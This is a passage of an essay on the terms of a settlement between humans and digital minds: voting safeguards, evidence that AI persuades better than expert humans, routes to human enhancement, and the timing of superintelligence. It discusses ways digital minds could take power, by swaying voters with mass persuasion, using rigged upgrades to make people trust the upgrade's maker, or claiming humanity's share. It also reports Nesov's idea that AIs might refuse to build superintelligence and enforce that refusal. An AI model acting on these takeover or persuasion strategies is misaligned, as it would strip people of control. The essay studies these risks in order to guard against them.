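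A simple parliamentary majority could abolish New Zealand's Māori seats. A human bloc would need stronger protection, such as a rule that only humans could vote to change it.

### A human chamber with a veto

Humans facing a united digital bloc would do better with a separate chamber that had to approve every law. If digital minds controlled the other chamber, each side would be critical to the only winning combination, so each would have a Banzhaf index of one half. But either side alone could only block changes, so digital minds could get their way by waiting whenever existing law favoured them. If the settlement had promised humans a fixed amount of computing capacity, for example, its relative value would keep falling, and humans could not use their veto to increase the amount.

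A human chamber's veto would be more useful if the laws that digital minds wanted had to be renewed regularly. The chamber could then ask for something in return for renewing, for example, permission to settle new star systems. Digital minds might respond by moving important decisions from the legislature to regulators, courts or companies, so the veto would have to cover those decisions too. A small chamber would also be easier to bribe or mislead than billions of voters.

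Lebanon has given fixed political shares to religious groups for more than eighty years, while their populations have changed. Its 1932 census counted a narrow Christian majority. Under a 1943 agreement, Christians held six seats in parliament for every five that Muslims held, and the president was always a Maronite Christian. No government has held a census since 1932, partly because the results would challenge these arrangements. The Muslim population grew faster, and Muslim demands for more power, Palestinian armed groups and foreign intervention all contributed to the civil war of 1975 to 1990. The 1989 agreement that helped end the war gave Christians and Muslims half the seats each and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet.

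Most estimates now put Christians at about a third of Lebanese citizens, so the fixed share still protects them. But their decline is small compared with humans falling from the whole electorate to a thousandth of it. Lebanon also shows how giving several groups the power to block decisions can stall a government. Major cabinet decisions need the support of two thirds of ministers, so slightly more than a third can stop them. Parliament left the presidency vacant from May 2014 to October 2016 and again from October 2022 to January 2025, because no faction could assemble enough support for a candidate.

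Lebanon reserves some seats for Christians, but voters of every religion in a district help choose who holds them, so a Christian member may depend mainly on Muslim voters. A settlement that reserved seats for humans but let everyone vote on who held them would have the same weakness, because digital minds could fill the seats with humans who agreed with them.

### Separate jurisdictions

Humans and digital minds could instead make laws for separate territories, so that copying in one had no effect on elections in the other. This would give humans secure control of local matters if the border held, but no say in what digital minds built outside it. The law would also have to decide who counted as a resident of each territory. Otherwise, a company could install a million digital minds in a server room on human land and demand votes for them.

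A federation could give each territory equal votes on shared matters, as the US Senate does for states, but a group could then gain votes by creating more territories. In 1889 and 1890 the United States admitted six thinly populated western states, including both halves of the Dakota Territory, which Republicans had wanted to divide. The new states added twelve senators, most of them Republicans at first. Digital minds could divide their own territory into a hundred new ones, so admitting a new member should require human consent.

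These rules work better together than alone. Copies could share votes in the common chamber, which would remove the electoral incentive to multiply. Humans could keep a fixed bloc of votes there and a veto over changes to its size. The bloc would give them a chance to get new policies passed when digital minds disagreed, and the veto would protect their share of the vote even if digital minds united against them.

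### Whether human votes would express human judgement

Humans could keep all these powers and still vote as digital minds wished, if digital minds were much better at persuading them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments to test whether AI already has that advantage. In total, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

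| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight hours on paid research, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was not statistically significant. Among participants who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the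 group of persuaders.

Speed explains much of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. Participants could barely tell which partners were giving them false information.

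In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. They also found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. One conversation is unlikely to change someone's politics for good, but a campaign needs the effect to last only until polling day. Digital minds could also talk to the same voters every week, though nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations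 accumulate.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to people who avoid such conversations or who discuss politics mainly with friends. Persuasion can also improve human judgement, as when a voter changes her mind after learning something true. The danger is greater if she hears only one side, as she might if all digital minds wanted the same result. In that case, the human bloc would also lose its casting vote.

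The experiment with slower AI suggests that election law could partly remedy the problem by requiring digital campaigners to write no more and no faster than people do. But each would still be as persuasive as a coached champion, and there could be one for every voter. Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting the most extreme persuasion until better defences exist, and giving people guardian AIs to help them evaluate what other AIs tell them. A voter who relied on a guardian would be trusting whoever built it, so she should be able to choose between guardians from rival makers.

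### Signs that the rules are failing

Election officials could recalculate every important vote as if the human bloc had voted the other way, and publish how many results would have changed. If there were two digital blocs of equal size that voted independently, about half the results would change. If the figure fell to one in twenty, humans would know they were losing power even though they still had as many votes. For a human chamber, officials could instead publish how many of its proposals became law and how many major decisions never came before it.

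Near-copies would be harder to detect because ballots are secret, but auditors could ask a few thousand digital voters the same 100 political questions. If two unrelated minds have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each question, the chance that they agree on all 100 is about one in five billion. Several perfect matches would strongly suggest that someone was evading the rule on shared votes. Owners could train their copies to disagree on a few questions, so auditors would have to keep changing the test.

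To detect persuasion, officials could ask a random group of citizens to study an issue for a month using human experts and no AI, then compare their vote with everyone else's. A gap that always favoured what digital minds wanted would give the public good reason to investigate. It would not prove manipulation, since AI might have given the wider public better information. The comparison would become less useful over time, as fewer people would have grown up without digital teachers.

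It would also be a bad sign if officials stopped publishing the number of digital minds. Lebanon's governments have avoided a census for over ninety years because the results would reopen the argument about who should hold power. A digital population could change more in a month than Lebanon's has in that time.

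## Giving people the means to enhance themselves

Property and votes can protect humans but still leave them weaker than digital minds. Trustees who cannot follow their manager's reasoning will approve whatever it proposes, and people who cannot inspect a treaty bot have to take someone else's word that it is safe. Uplift would address this weakness directly, because humans who became as capable as the minds around them could check what those minds told them and defend their own interests. Yudkowsky wants people to grow up into Minds for much the same reason.

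A promise to enhance people depends on technology that can do it, and nothing that exists today comes close. The possible routes are genetic and medical enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation.

### Genes and medicine

Parents who use IVF can already compare embryos by genetic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of DNA variants. Suppose a score accounted for 10% of the variation in IQ. If parents picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos, the expected gain would be

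1.54 × 15 × √(0.10 / 2) ≈ 5 points

The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The formula halves the 10% because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings. A score that captured all the genetic influence on IQ (perhaps half of the variation) would raise the gain to about 11.5 points.

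Four generations of perfect selection would take about a century and add about 46 points, if the gain per generation never shrank. A digital mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 100,000 years in that time. Selection also would not help people already alive.

Editing an adult's genes is harder. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with the first gene-editing therapy designed for a single patient. The therapy corrected one mutation in his liver cells, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants, many of which act while the brain is developing. Neurons are also harder to reach than liver cells. Even after a very successful treatment, the speed of neurons would still limit how fast the patient could think.

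This route is still worth having because it is the least drastic. People slightly cleverer than anyone alive today might be better at judging whether the other routes are safe.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and turns it into commands for a machine. Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, uses a robot to insert flexible electrode threads into the brain. The threads connect to an implant in the skull, and software works out which movement the person is trying to make.

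Neuralink announced in January 2026 that it had 21 participants. By November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains investigational, since permission to run a trial is not approval of the implant.

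Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects Neuralink's own figures for its brain implant. An able-bodied person using a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits (yes-or-no choices) a second, and one participant exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The company hopes to reach 140, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), but that is only the speed of ordinary conversation. The implant restores abilities to paralysed people but does not raise them far beyond what other people can already do.

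More electrodes may not change this. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) draws on a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people doing very different tasks produce only about 10 bits a second of information that affects the outcome. In typing, the choice of key affects the outcome, but small differences in how a finger reaches the key do not. Better electrodes could record the finger's movement in more detail, but the typist would still have to decide what to write. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a vast number of channels might eventually match a phone call.

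At 10 bits a second, someone awake for 16 hours produces about 72 kilobytes of decisions a day. The 10-bit estimate comes from people acting through ordinary bodies, so it may not apply to an implant that linked parts of the brain directly to an outside memory. Nobody has built an implant that does this for thought.

An implant could instead keep its user in constant contact with an AI. She would get better answers, but the AI would do the thinking, and she would depend on it as much as someone who typed questions to it. The implant would increase her influence only if she could tell when the AI was wrong.

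### Whole brain emulation

Of these routes, only emulation could escape the limits of biology altogether, because it would move the person onto hardware. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that produce them. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, the model would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

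Building an emulation requires a map of one particular brain and a set of rules for how its neurons work and change. To make the map, technicians preserve the brain, image it, usually after slicing it up, and trace every neuron through the images. The process destroys the brain. Distinguishing individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo whose author produced many of its rough estimates with the AI system Claude. The best methods for imaging living brains are far too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep. According to the memo, even a superintelligence probably couldn't get around this.

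The largest complete map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many, and they say that modelling it "remains out of reach". Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping at roughly $100 a neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. According to the memo, imaging alone would cost about $4 billion with optimised equipment, and AI is expected to take over most of the tracing.

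Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its connections. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of what it called an uploaded fruit fly, which walked, groomed itself and ate. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how little of such a model comes from measurement. In a 2024 model from a Berkeley laboratory, the fly's map supplied the wiring and the number of contacts between cells. Another program predicted which chemical each synapse used, and every neuron had the same firing threshold because nobody could measure each neuron's own. When researchers activated the simulated sugar sensors, the signal reached the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some were right and others wrong. A human emulation built this way might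 behave like a person, but it would be hard to tell whether it was the person whose brain was mapped.

Recordings of living brains could supply the missing values. But Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the most complete recording of single neurons covers about half of a tiny worm's neurons for a few minutes.

Computers have already run much larger models with less biological detail. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* (2025) describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of real-time speed. Schons points out that they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses.

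Learning is the largest gap. Most of these models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they cannot form memories, and someone who could never remember a new conversation would hardly have been uplifted. According to the memo, such models can behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most.

Even a complete emulation would be expensive at first. The memo estimates that it would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. At 20,000 chips and $2 per chip-hour, running one person would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. On current hardware, that person could run at up to about five times human speed. Bostrom and Shulman expect uploaded people to become orders of magnitude faster, and Hanson's emulation economy depends on such gains, but they would require much better hardware.

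The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts complete fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away and a human one probably a few decades away. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a human emulation, with a margin of 20 to 50 years. If AI could do all the research, digital minds would be running laboratories before the first human was emulated. According to the memo, the work might then take as little as six months, and quite possibly more than a year, because chemistry and cell growth would still take time.

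### A protocol for uplift

Drafters therefore have to promise means of enhancement that nobody can deliver yet, and protect the people who will use them in unforeseeable conditions. Bostrom and Shulman propose some of the necessary safeguards in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. The other safeguards in the table are inferences from the problems that uplift would raise.

| Step | Basis |
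|---|---|
| 1. Everyone has an option on uplift that never lapses | Bostrom and Shulman propose the option; its permanence is inferred |
| 2. A trust holds matter and computing capacity for each person's later growth | Inferred |
| 3. Nobody changes without informed consent | Bostrom and Shulman |
| 4. Changes come in small stages | Inferred from their advice against early permanent choices |
| 5. A saved earlier self approves or vetoes each change | Bostrom and Shulman, for digital minds |
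| 6. Copies share their original's entitlements | They propose limits on copying; the sharing rule is inferred |
| 7. People who decline keep their full rights | Inferred |

The option to enhance oneself should have no deadline, because a deadline would force people to choose while they knew least. Someone who refuses at thirty should be able to accept at ninety, and people not yet born should have the same option. It is harder to keep the option open for people who die before the technology exists. About 60 million people die each year, so if emulation took 25 years to arrive, some 1.5 billion would miss it.

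A settlement could offer to preserve dying people's brains for later scanning, an idea raised in the replies to Nesov's post. One reader pointed out that nobody can revive even a frozen mouse, and doubted that storage would survive an upheaval. The reply was that a future civilisation would only need to work out the brain's wiring from its remains, not revive it, and that a storage flask needs more liquid nitrogen only every few days or weeks. Nobody knows whether enough of a person survives preservation, so drafters should treat it as a gamble worth offering, but not as a substitute for giving living people the means to enhance themselves.

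The option to enhance oneself is useless if digital minds have already taken the resources needed to exercise it, because matter limits how far a mind can grow. Emulating 8 billion people at 20,000 chips each would take 160 trillion chips, 1.6 million times the 100 million H100-equivalents that a forecast cited in the memo expects worldwide by the end of 2027. At 700 watts a chip, they would use nearly two thirds of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Better hardware would reduce these figures enormously, but growing far beyond the human level would raise them again, so most of the resources held in trust should be away from Earth.

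Each person's portion should be separate. If early users could draw on a common pool, people who waited would find it empty. Trustees could lease out unused portions for short periods, as long as they could recover them when the owner asked.

Consent is unusually difficult here because the change can alter the motives of the person who might otherwise regret it. Bostrom and Shulman worry that ill-informed people will fail to foresee a drawback and then, with their new motives, no longer want to go back. They would therefore strengthen the usual standards for consent and restrict some kinds of modification. Applicants should be able to talk to people who have already made the change, including some who disliked it, and should take advice from someone who is not selling it. Any change that removes the wish to reverse it should require a much longer waiting period, and perhaps be banned until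 people understand such changes better.

If people enhance themselves in small stages, they can find out what each change does before making the next. A person might double her working memory, live with it for a year, and only then increase her speed. With emulation, the largest step has to come first, and people cannot try it temporarily because scanning destroys the brain. The best available protection is to require successful emulations of animals, then long experience with volunteers who would otherwise die soon.

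Once a person is digital, technicians can save her exact state before each change. Later they can run the saved version, show it what she has become, and let it approve or veto the result. A biological brain cannot be saved this way, so people with implants or altered genes would have to rely on written instructions and friends who knew them before.

Suppose a person enhanced herself in stages, each stage preserved 98% of what she valued, and each version was content with the next. After 50 stages, only 36% would remain (0.98⁵⁰), although no version had objected. The original version should therefore review all the changes so far from time to time, while the latest version reviews the latest stage. But the original can be wrong too, just as many ten-year-olds would veto the love affairs they will have at twenty-five. The original could have an absolute veto over a short list of losses that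 the person drew up in advance, such as the loss of concern for her children, and only a right to delay other changes until someone had explained them.

A veto would also be cruel if it deleted the later version, who may by then have a year of memories and not want to disappear. It should instead stop her from enhancing herself further and switch off the disputed ability, leaving her alive to contest the decision.

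Saved selves also create a danger. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its weaknesses and then use the results against every other copy. Someone who stole a saved self could rehearse a fraud on it a million times before trying it on the owner. To reduce this risk, several independent custodians should each hold part of the key, and they should activate the saved self only for reviews.

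**Step 6.** An emulated human could multiply as easily as any other digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman point out that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. The individual would sincerely consent each time, so consent alone is not enough to prevent this. Emulated humans should therefore follow the same rule as other digital minds, with copies sharing their original's vote and portion of the trust. A saved self that runs only to conduct a review should have no vote but should be free to refuse the task.

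Someone who declines enhancement should keep the same share, vote and legal standing as someone who accepts it. She should also be able to live among others who have declined, with courts and hospitals that do not require an implant. Her portion of the trust should stay in her name, because spending it on people who accepted would punish her for refusing.

### Survivors or successors

An emulated person is a digital mind and no longer a biological human. If everyone alive chose emulation, biological humans would have no influence, even though everyone who signed the settlement might still be voting under it. Whether humans would have kept their influence or handed it to successors depends on what makes someone human.

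On a bodily view, a human is a living human organism, so a woman with an implant is still human, but her emulation is a new being with her memories. Uplift by emulation could then gradually eliminate humanity without forcing anyone. If 1% of the remaining biological humans chose it each year, and births only replaced ordinary deaths, a population of 8 billion would fall to about 53 million after 500 years. A reader of Nesov's post had a similar reservation, though he was concerned more with consciousness than the body. He thought a restored copy would be like a twin who had split off later than usual, and he saw no strong reason to want one made if it did not continue his own first-person experience.

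On a psychological view, people survive as long as their memories, character and intentions continue in the right way. Bostrom and Shulman hold that emulation can count as survival, and compare it to regaining consciousness after a coma. On this view, uplifted people carry human influence with them. However, a technician could start two emulations from one scan of a woman. Both would remember being her, but they would be two people, so they could not both be identical to her. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological continuity is what matters, even where identity fails. A settlement could follow Parfit by treating both emulations as continuing her life, while giving them one vote between them.

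Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a lineage view, defining "the future of humanity" as all the future developments and minds that originate as modern human civilisation. This future may eventually contain few or no biological humans, and many of its members will probably never have been human. The definition excludes sufficiently alien AIs unless humanity, after reflection, properly understands and endorses them as a good part of its future.

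| Case | Bodily view | Psychological view | Lineage view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman with a brain implant | Still human | The same person | Included |
| An emulation of her | A successor | The same person | Included |
| Her emulation after many upgrades | A successor | Depends how much continues, and how | Included if humanity still endorses what she has become |
| People rebuilt from genes and archives after everyone has died | Human, but new | New people | Included |
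| An AI that humans made and later endorsed | Not human | A different person | Included |
| An alien AI that seized power and claims to be humanity's heir | Not human | A different person | Excluded without that endorsement |

The lineage view is a reasonable way to judge the very long run, because it would be odd to call humanity a failure for having grown, but it is a dangerous basis for a contract. Every AI trained on human writing descends from human civilisation in some sense, so the definition depends almost entirely on the endorsement. If digital minds could persuade or modify the people giving it, or had already joined the group and could vote on new members, they could make themselves humanity's heirs and lawfully take the reserved share.

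Drafters can use each view for a different purpose without settling the philosophy. The psychological view suits individual rights, so that nobody loses a vote or a share by changing bodies. The bodily view suits a separate minimum for people who remain biological, however few they become. This minimum would include Earth and a guaranteed bloc of votes. The lineage view could govern the admission of minds that were never human. They might join humanity with its consent, but biological and emulated humans should both have to approve them in separate votes, and new members should bring their own resources instead of dividing the human share.

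Emulated humans would also need proof that they were emulations. Otherwise, a company could sell an imitation trained on the buyer's diaries, which might convince the buyer's family, and then control its vote. Inspectors would have to examine how the program worked as well as how it behaved.

### Drift, pressure and head starts

Values might drift because the technology was faulty. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and the memo cites a single genetic difference that measurably affects cognitive style. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning would probably resemble someone under the long-term influence of a drug, recognisably the same person but with altered emotions and personality. It also says the emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". Making someone much cleverer would be a far larger change than any of these.

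People's values also change without upgrades. Few adults have the values they had at fifteen, and someone who lived for centuries in an ordinary body would probably change a great deal. But no company designs those changes, whereas whoever wrote the code for an upgrade could make millions of people slightly more trusting of the writer, perhaps without any of them noticing. Saved selves would help to catch this kind of manipulation, and rival developers should audit each other's upgrades.

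Competition might make uplift compulsory in practice. Bostrom and Shulman list employers, religious authorities, political movements and friends as possible sources of pressure, and are particularly worried about factions that press members to adopt extreme loyalty. A reserved share would protect people from employers, because nobody would have to work, but it would protect them less from political pressure. If uplifted people won every argument, those who had declined uplift would have to accept it too or lose any real influence, even among humans. People have faced similar pressure to learn to read, and few now regret it, but reading doesn't usually change what someone loves. The minimum bloc of votes for biological humans would reduce the pressure without removing it. A settlement could also forbid modifications that instil loyalty to any party, government or firm.

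The first people to be uplifted might dominate the rest. Emulation would cost $350 million a year, so only billionaires and governments could afford it at first. If capability doubled every year and most people started five years late, the first users would be 32 times as capable as everyone else while the doubling continued. The limited supply of matter would eventually end this growth, and latecomers could then catch up if the trust still held their portions, but the leaders would have time to rewrite the rules before then.

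Waiting until everyone could be uplifted at once would avoid this, but the wait would be long. The memo estimates that imaging one brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes. At that rate, imaging 8 billion brains within a century would take about 1.3 trillion microscopes. A lottery for the first places would be fairer than selling them, and a cap on each person's capacity, rising as more people joined, would limit the earliest users' lead. Drafters should also bar those users from voting on the cap.

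Finally, uplifted humans might still be outcompeted by minds designed from scratch. By the memo's calculation, the chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The brain evolved under constraints from chemistry, energy and childbirth, and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, so a faithful emulation would inherit the brain's inefficiency. Engineers could compress the emulation or replace parts of it, but the more they replaced, the less clear it would be that the result was still the same person. The memo concludes that starting from an emulation could produce a competitive superintelligence only if everyone else stopped improving AI.

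This is a serious objection to relying on uplift alone, but it is less damaging if humans don't have to compete for their living. An owner with secure property does not need to be the best mind in the economy, but she does need to understand her advisers well enough to dismiss a bad one. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding it, so people might manage this while well behind the most capable minds, though not from arbitrarily far behind. Uplift would make property and votes much more effective, but it would also depend on them, since enhanced people would need matter to grow and political power to keep it.

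### Signs that uplift is failing

Statisticians could compare the greatest capacity available to any human with that of the strongest digital minds. If the gap kept widening even as people improved every year, the option to enhance themselves would be losing its value. The trust should report how much of its capacity it could deliver within a year, because people who want to enhance themselves can't use chips that are permanently leased to someone else.

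The number of vetoes would help show whether the reviews were working. If one change in a thousand went badly, a million reviews should produce about a thousand vetoes. If there were none, officials should suspect that someone was choosing which evidence the saved selves saw, or had learned how to persuade them. Officials should also check whether those who used the veto got back the abilities and contacts they had before, because the right to stop would mean little if none of them did.

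To detect drift, researchers could ask people the same questions about their values before and after each stage, and compare the changes with those in similar people who had waited. Some change would be normal, but it would be alarming if customers of different suppliers moved in different directions, each group towards what its supplier wanted.

People's reasons for seeking enhancement would show whether they were under pressure. An applicant who says she can no longer get a hearing in court without it is not choosing freely, unlike one who says she wants to understand physics. If reasons like the court hearing became common, the settlement would be failing people who declined enhancement, even if every applicant had signed a consent form.

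## Choosing when to fix the terms

The option to enhance oneself could stay open for ever, but humans would have to secure it while they still had something to bargain with. Today they own nearly all wealth, and no data centre could run for long without human engineers. Under full automation they would still own a great deal at first, but nobody would need their work. Their bargaining position will probably weaken the longer they wait.

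If they settle now, though, they will do so without knowing which digital minds will be conscious, what those minds will want, or what uplift will do to people. A bad early term may also be impossible to undo. In 1787 the smaller American states won equal votes in the Senate, and the constitution forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote without its consent. Virginia soon had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, and each still has two senators. This permanence served the small states, because a promise that the large states could easily withdraw would have been worth little to them.

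Suppose humans could obtain a tenth of all resources today, with a 50% chance that the terms contain a mistake that eventually makes the share worthless. If they waited ten years, they might cut that chance to 10%, but they could obtain only 3% of resources. On average, they would keep 5% by settling now and 2.7% by waiting. If they settled now with an amendment procedure that corrected three in five such mistakes, the average would rise to 8%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a way to correct mistakes can be worth more than extra time to avoid them.

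They also assume that humans can't change the date when digital minds arrive. If humans could delay it, they would keep their bargaining power while they learned more.

### What a thousand-year delay would cost in galaxies

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that most debates about the timing of AI use the wrong timescale. If AIs gave humanity a small share of the cosmos within ten years, humanity would lose the chance to get much more by waiting. He suggests that the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability as AIs improve themselves, could start in as little as 1,000 years. He doesn't calculate how many galaxies humanity would lose by waiting, but Ord provides the figures to do so.

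A signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year each year, because the expansion of space carries the most distant galaxies out of reach. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

Ord puts this annual loss at one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies out of 20 billion. The table multiplies that loss by the length of the delay. Its last column assumes that deaths continue at 170,000 a day, the figure in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

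| Delay | Galaxies lost | Fraction of the total | Deaths at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 3 | 1 in 5 billion | 62 million |
| 10 years | About 30 | 1 in 500 million | 620 million |
| 100 years | About 300 | 1 in 50 million | 6.2 billion |
| 1,000 years | About 3,000 | 1 in 5 million | 62 billion |

Three thousand galaxies would provide nearly 40,000 stars for each person alive today, but they are only 0.00002% of what is within reach. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves, by even one part in 5 billion, either the chance of surviving until departure or the quality of what people later do in each galaxy. Suppose humanity had a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the endowment. If physics were the only reason not to wait, raising that chance to 2.0000004% would justify a 1,000-year delay.

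Ord finds similar proportional losses for slower ships, provided they travel faster than 2% of the speed of light. The starlight lost in 1,000 years would also be negligible. He assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, his limits would no longer apply and the loss from delay would presumably be even smaller.

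Other dangers on Earth matter far more. If each year carried a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that ended civilisation, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving the 1,000 years. Nesov replies that people cause almost all such risks on this timescale, and that a humanity able to enforce a lasting pause could probably prevent other disasters too. This is plausible for nuclear war, since the governments that might fight would already be cooperating on the pause. It is less convincing for engineered diseases, because a small laboratory is easier to hide than a large data centre.

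### The people who would die waiting

Nesov accepts that there is still a case for speed if the health of people now alive matters more than humanity's whole future. He doubts that many people really hold this view, because so few sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. But someone who thinks cryonics is hopeless can still want a cure for cancer.

Bostrom takes the interests of the living seriously and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it gave everyone the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, would raise life expectancy compared with never launching if

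(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Neither figure is a recommended level of risk, because people could also wait for a safer system.

His timing model compares the deaths during a delay with the progress in safety. Suppose 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by 1.9 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die first and lose an 81% chance of a successful launch, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. The best delay would be about nine years if the risk started at 50%, and eight months if it started at 20%.

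In most of the cases Bostrom models, the best delay is less than ten years. The longest delays are best when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He expects research to go fastest once people can study the finished system directly, so in many cases the best plan is to build it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment.

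Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads this as mostly an argument for rushing, and finds acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. The models do support pauses, but they leave out most of what matters to a settlement. They measure the length and quality of people's lives but not who makes decisions, so living 1,400 years in an ornamental role would count as a complete success. They also exclude people not yet born. Bostrom had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside for length, according to a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His results give a reasonable estimate of how much people alive today would lose from delay, but they are a poor guide to how long humanity should wait.

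Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. This could weaken humans in negotiations, because whoever offered cures soon could win millions of dying people's support for terms that gave later generations almost nothing.

Better medicine would reduce that pressure. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. Governments that wanted time to negotiate should therefore fund medical research first, including narrow AI systems that can design drugs but cannot run an economy.

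### Rivals who do not wait

Nesov's delay loses little only if everyone observes it. If all parties stay at home for a year, they lose one galaxy in 5 billion, but a party that stays while another leaves could lose nearly everything to the one that left.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move to less scrupulous countries or work in secret. An exemption for national security could shift the work from companies to armies, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving humans less time to bargain than if they had never paused. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another.

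The longer a pause has to last, the harder it is to maintain. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a pause would need a yearly risk of collapse below about 0.07%. Its enforcers would have to inspect every large computing facility for forty generations, and Bostrom warns that such a strong control apparatus could push the future in a totalitarian direction. In that case, a few humans would have taken away the influence that the pause was meant to protect for everyone.

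The first AIs able to do research without human help might support a pause themselves. Nesov suggests that they could refuse to build superintelligence until they knew how to make it safe for themselves, and that influential groups of them could enforce the refusal, perhaps for decades. A reader thought this unlikely because it would require AIs to be as attached to their present values as many people are. Even if Nesov is right, humans might voluntarily hand over control during those decades, so a pause led by AIs would give humans more time to bargain but might not preserve their leverage.

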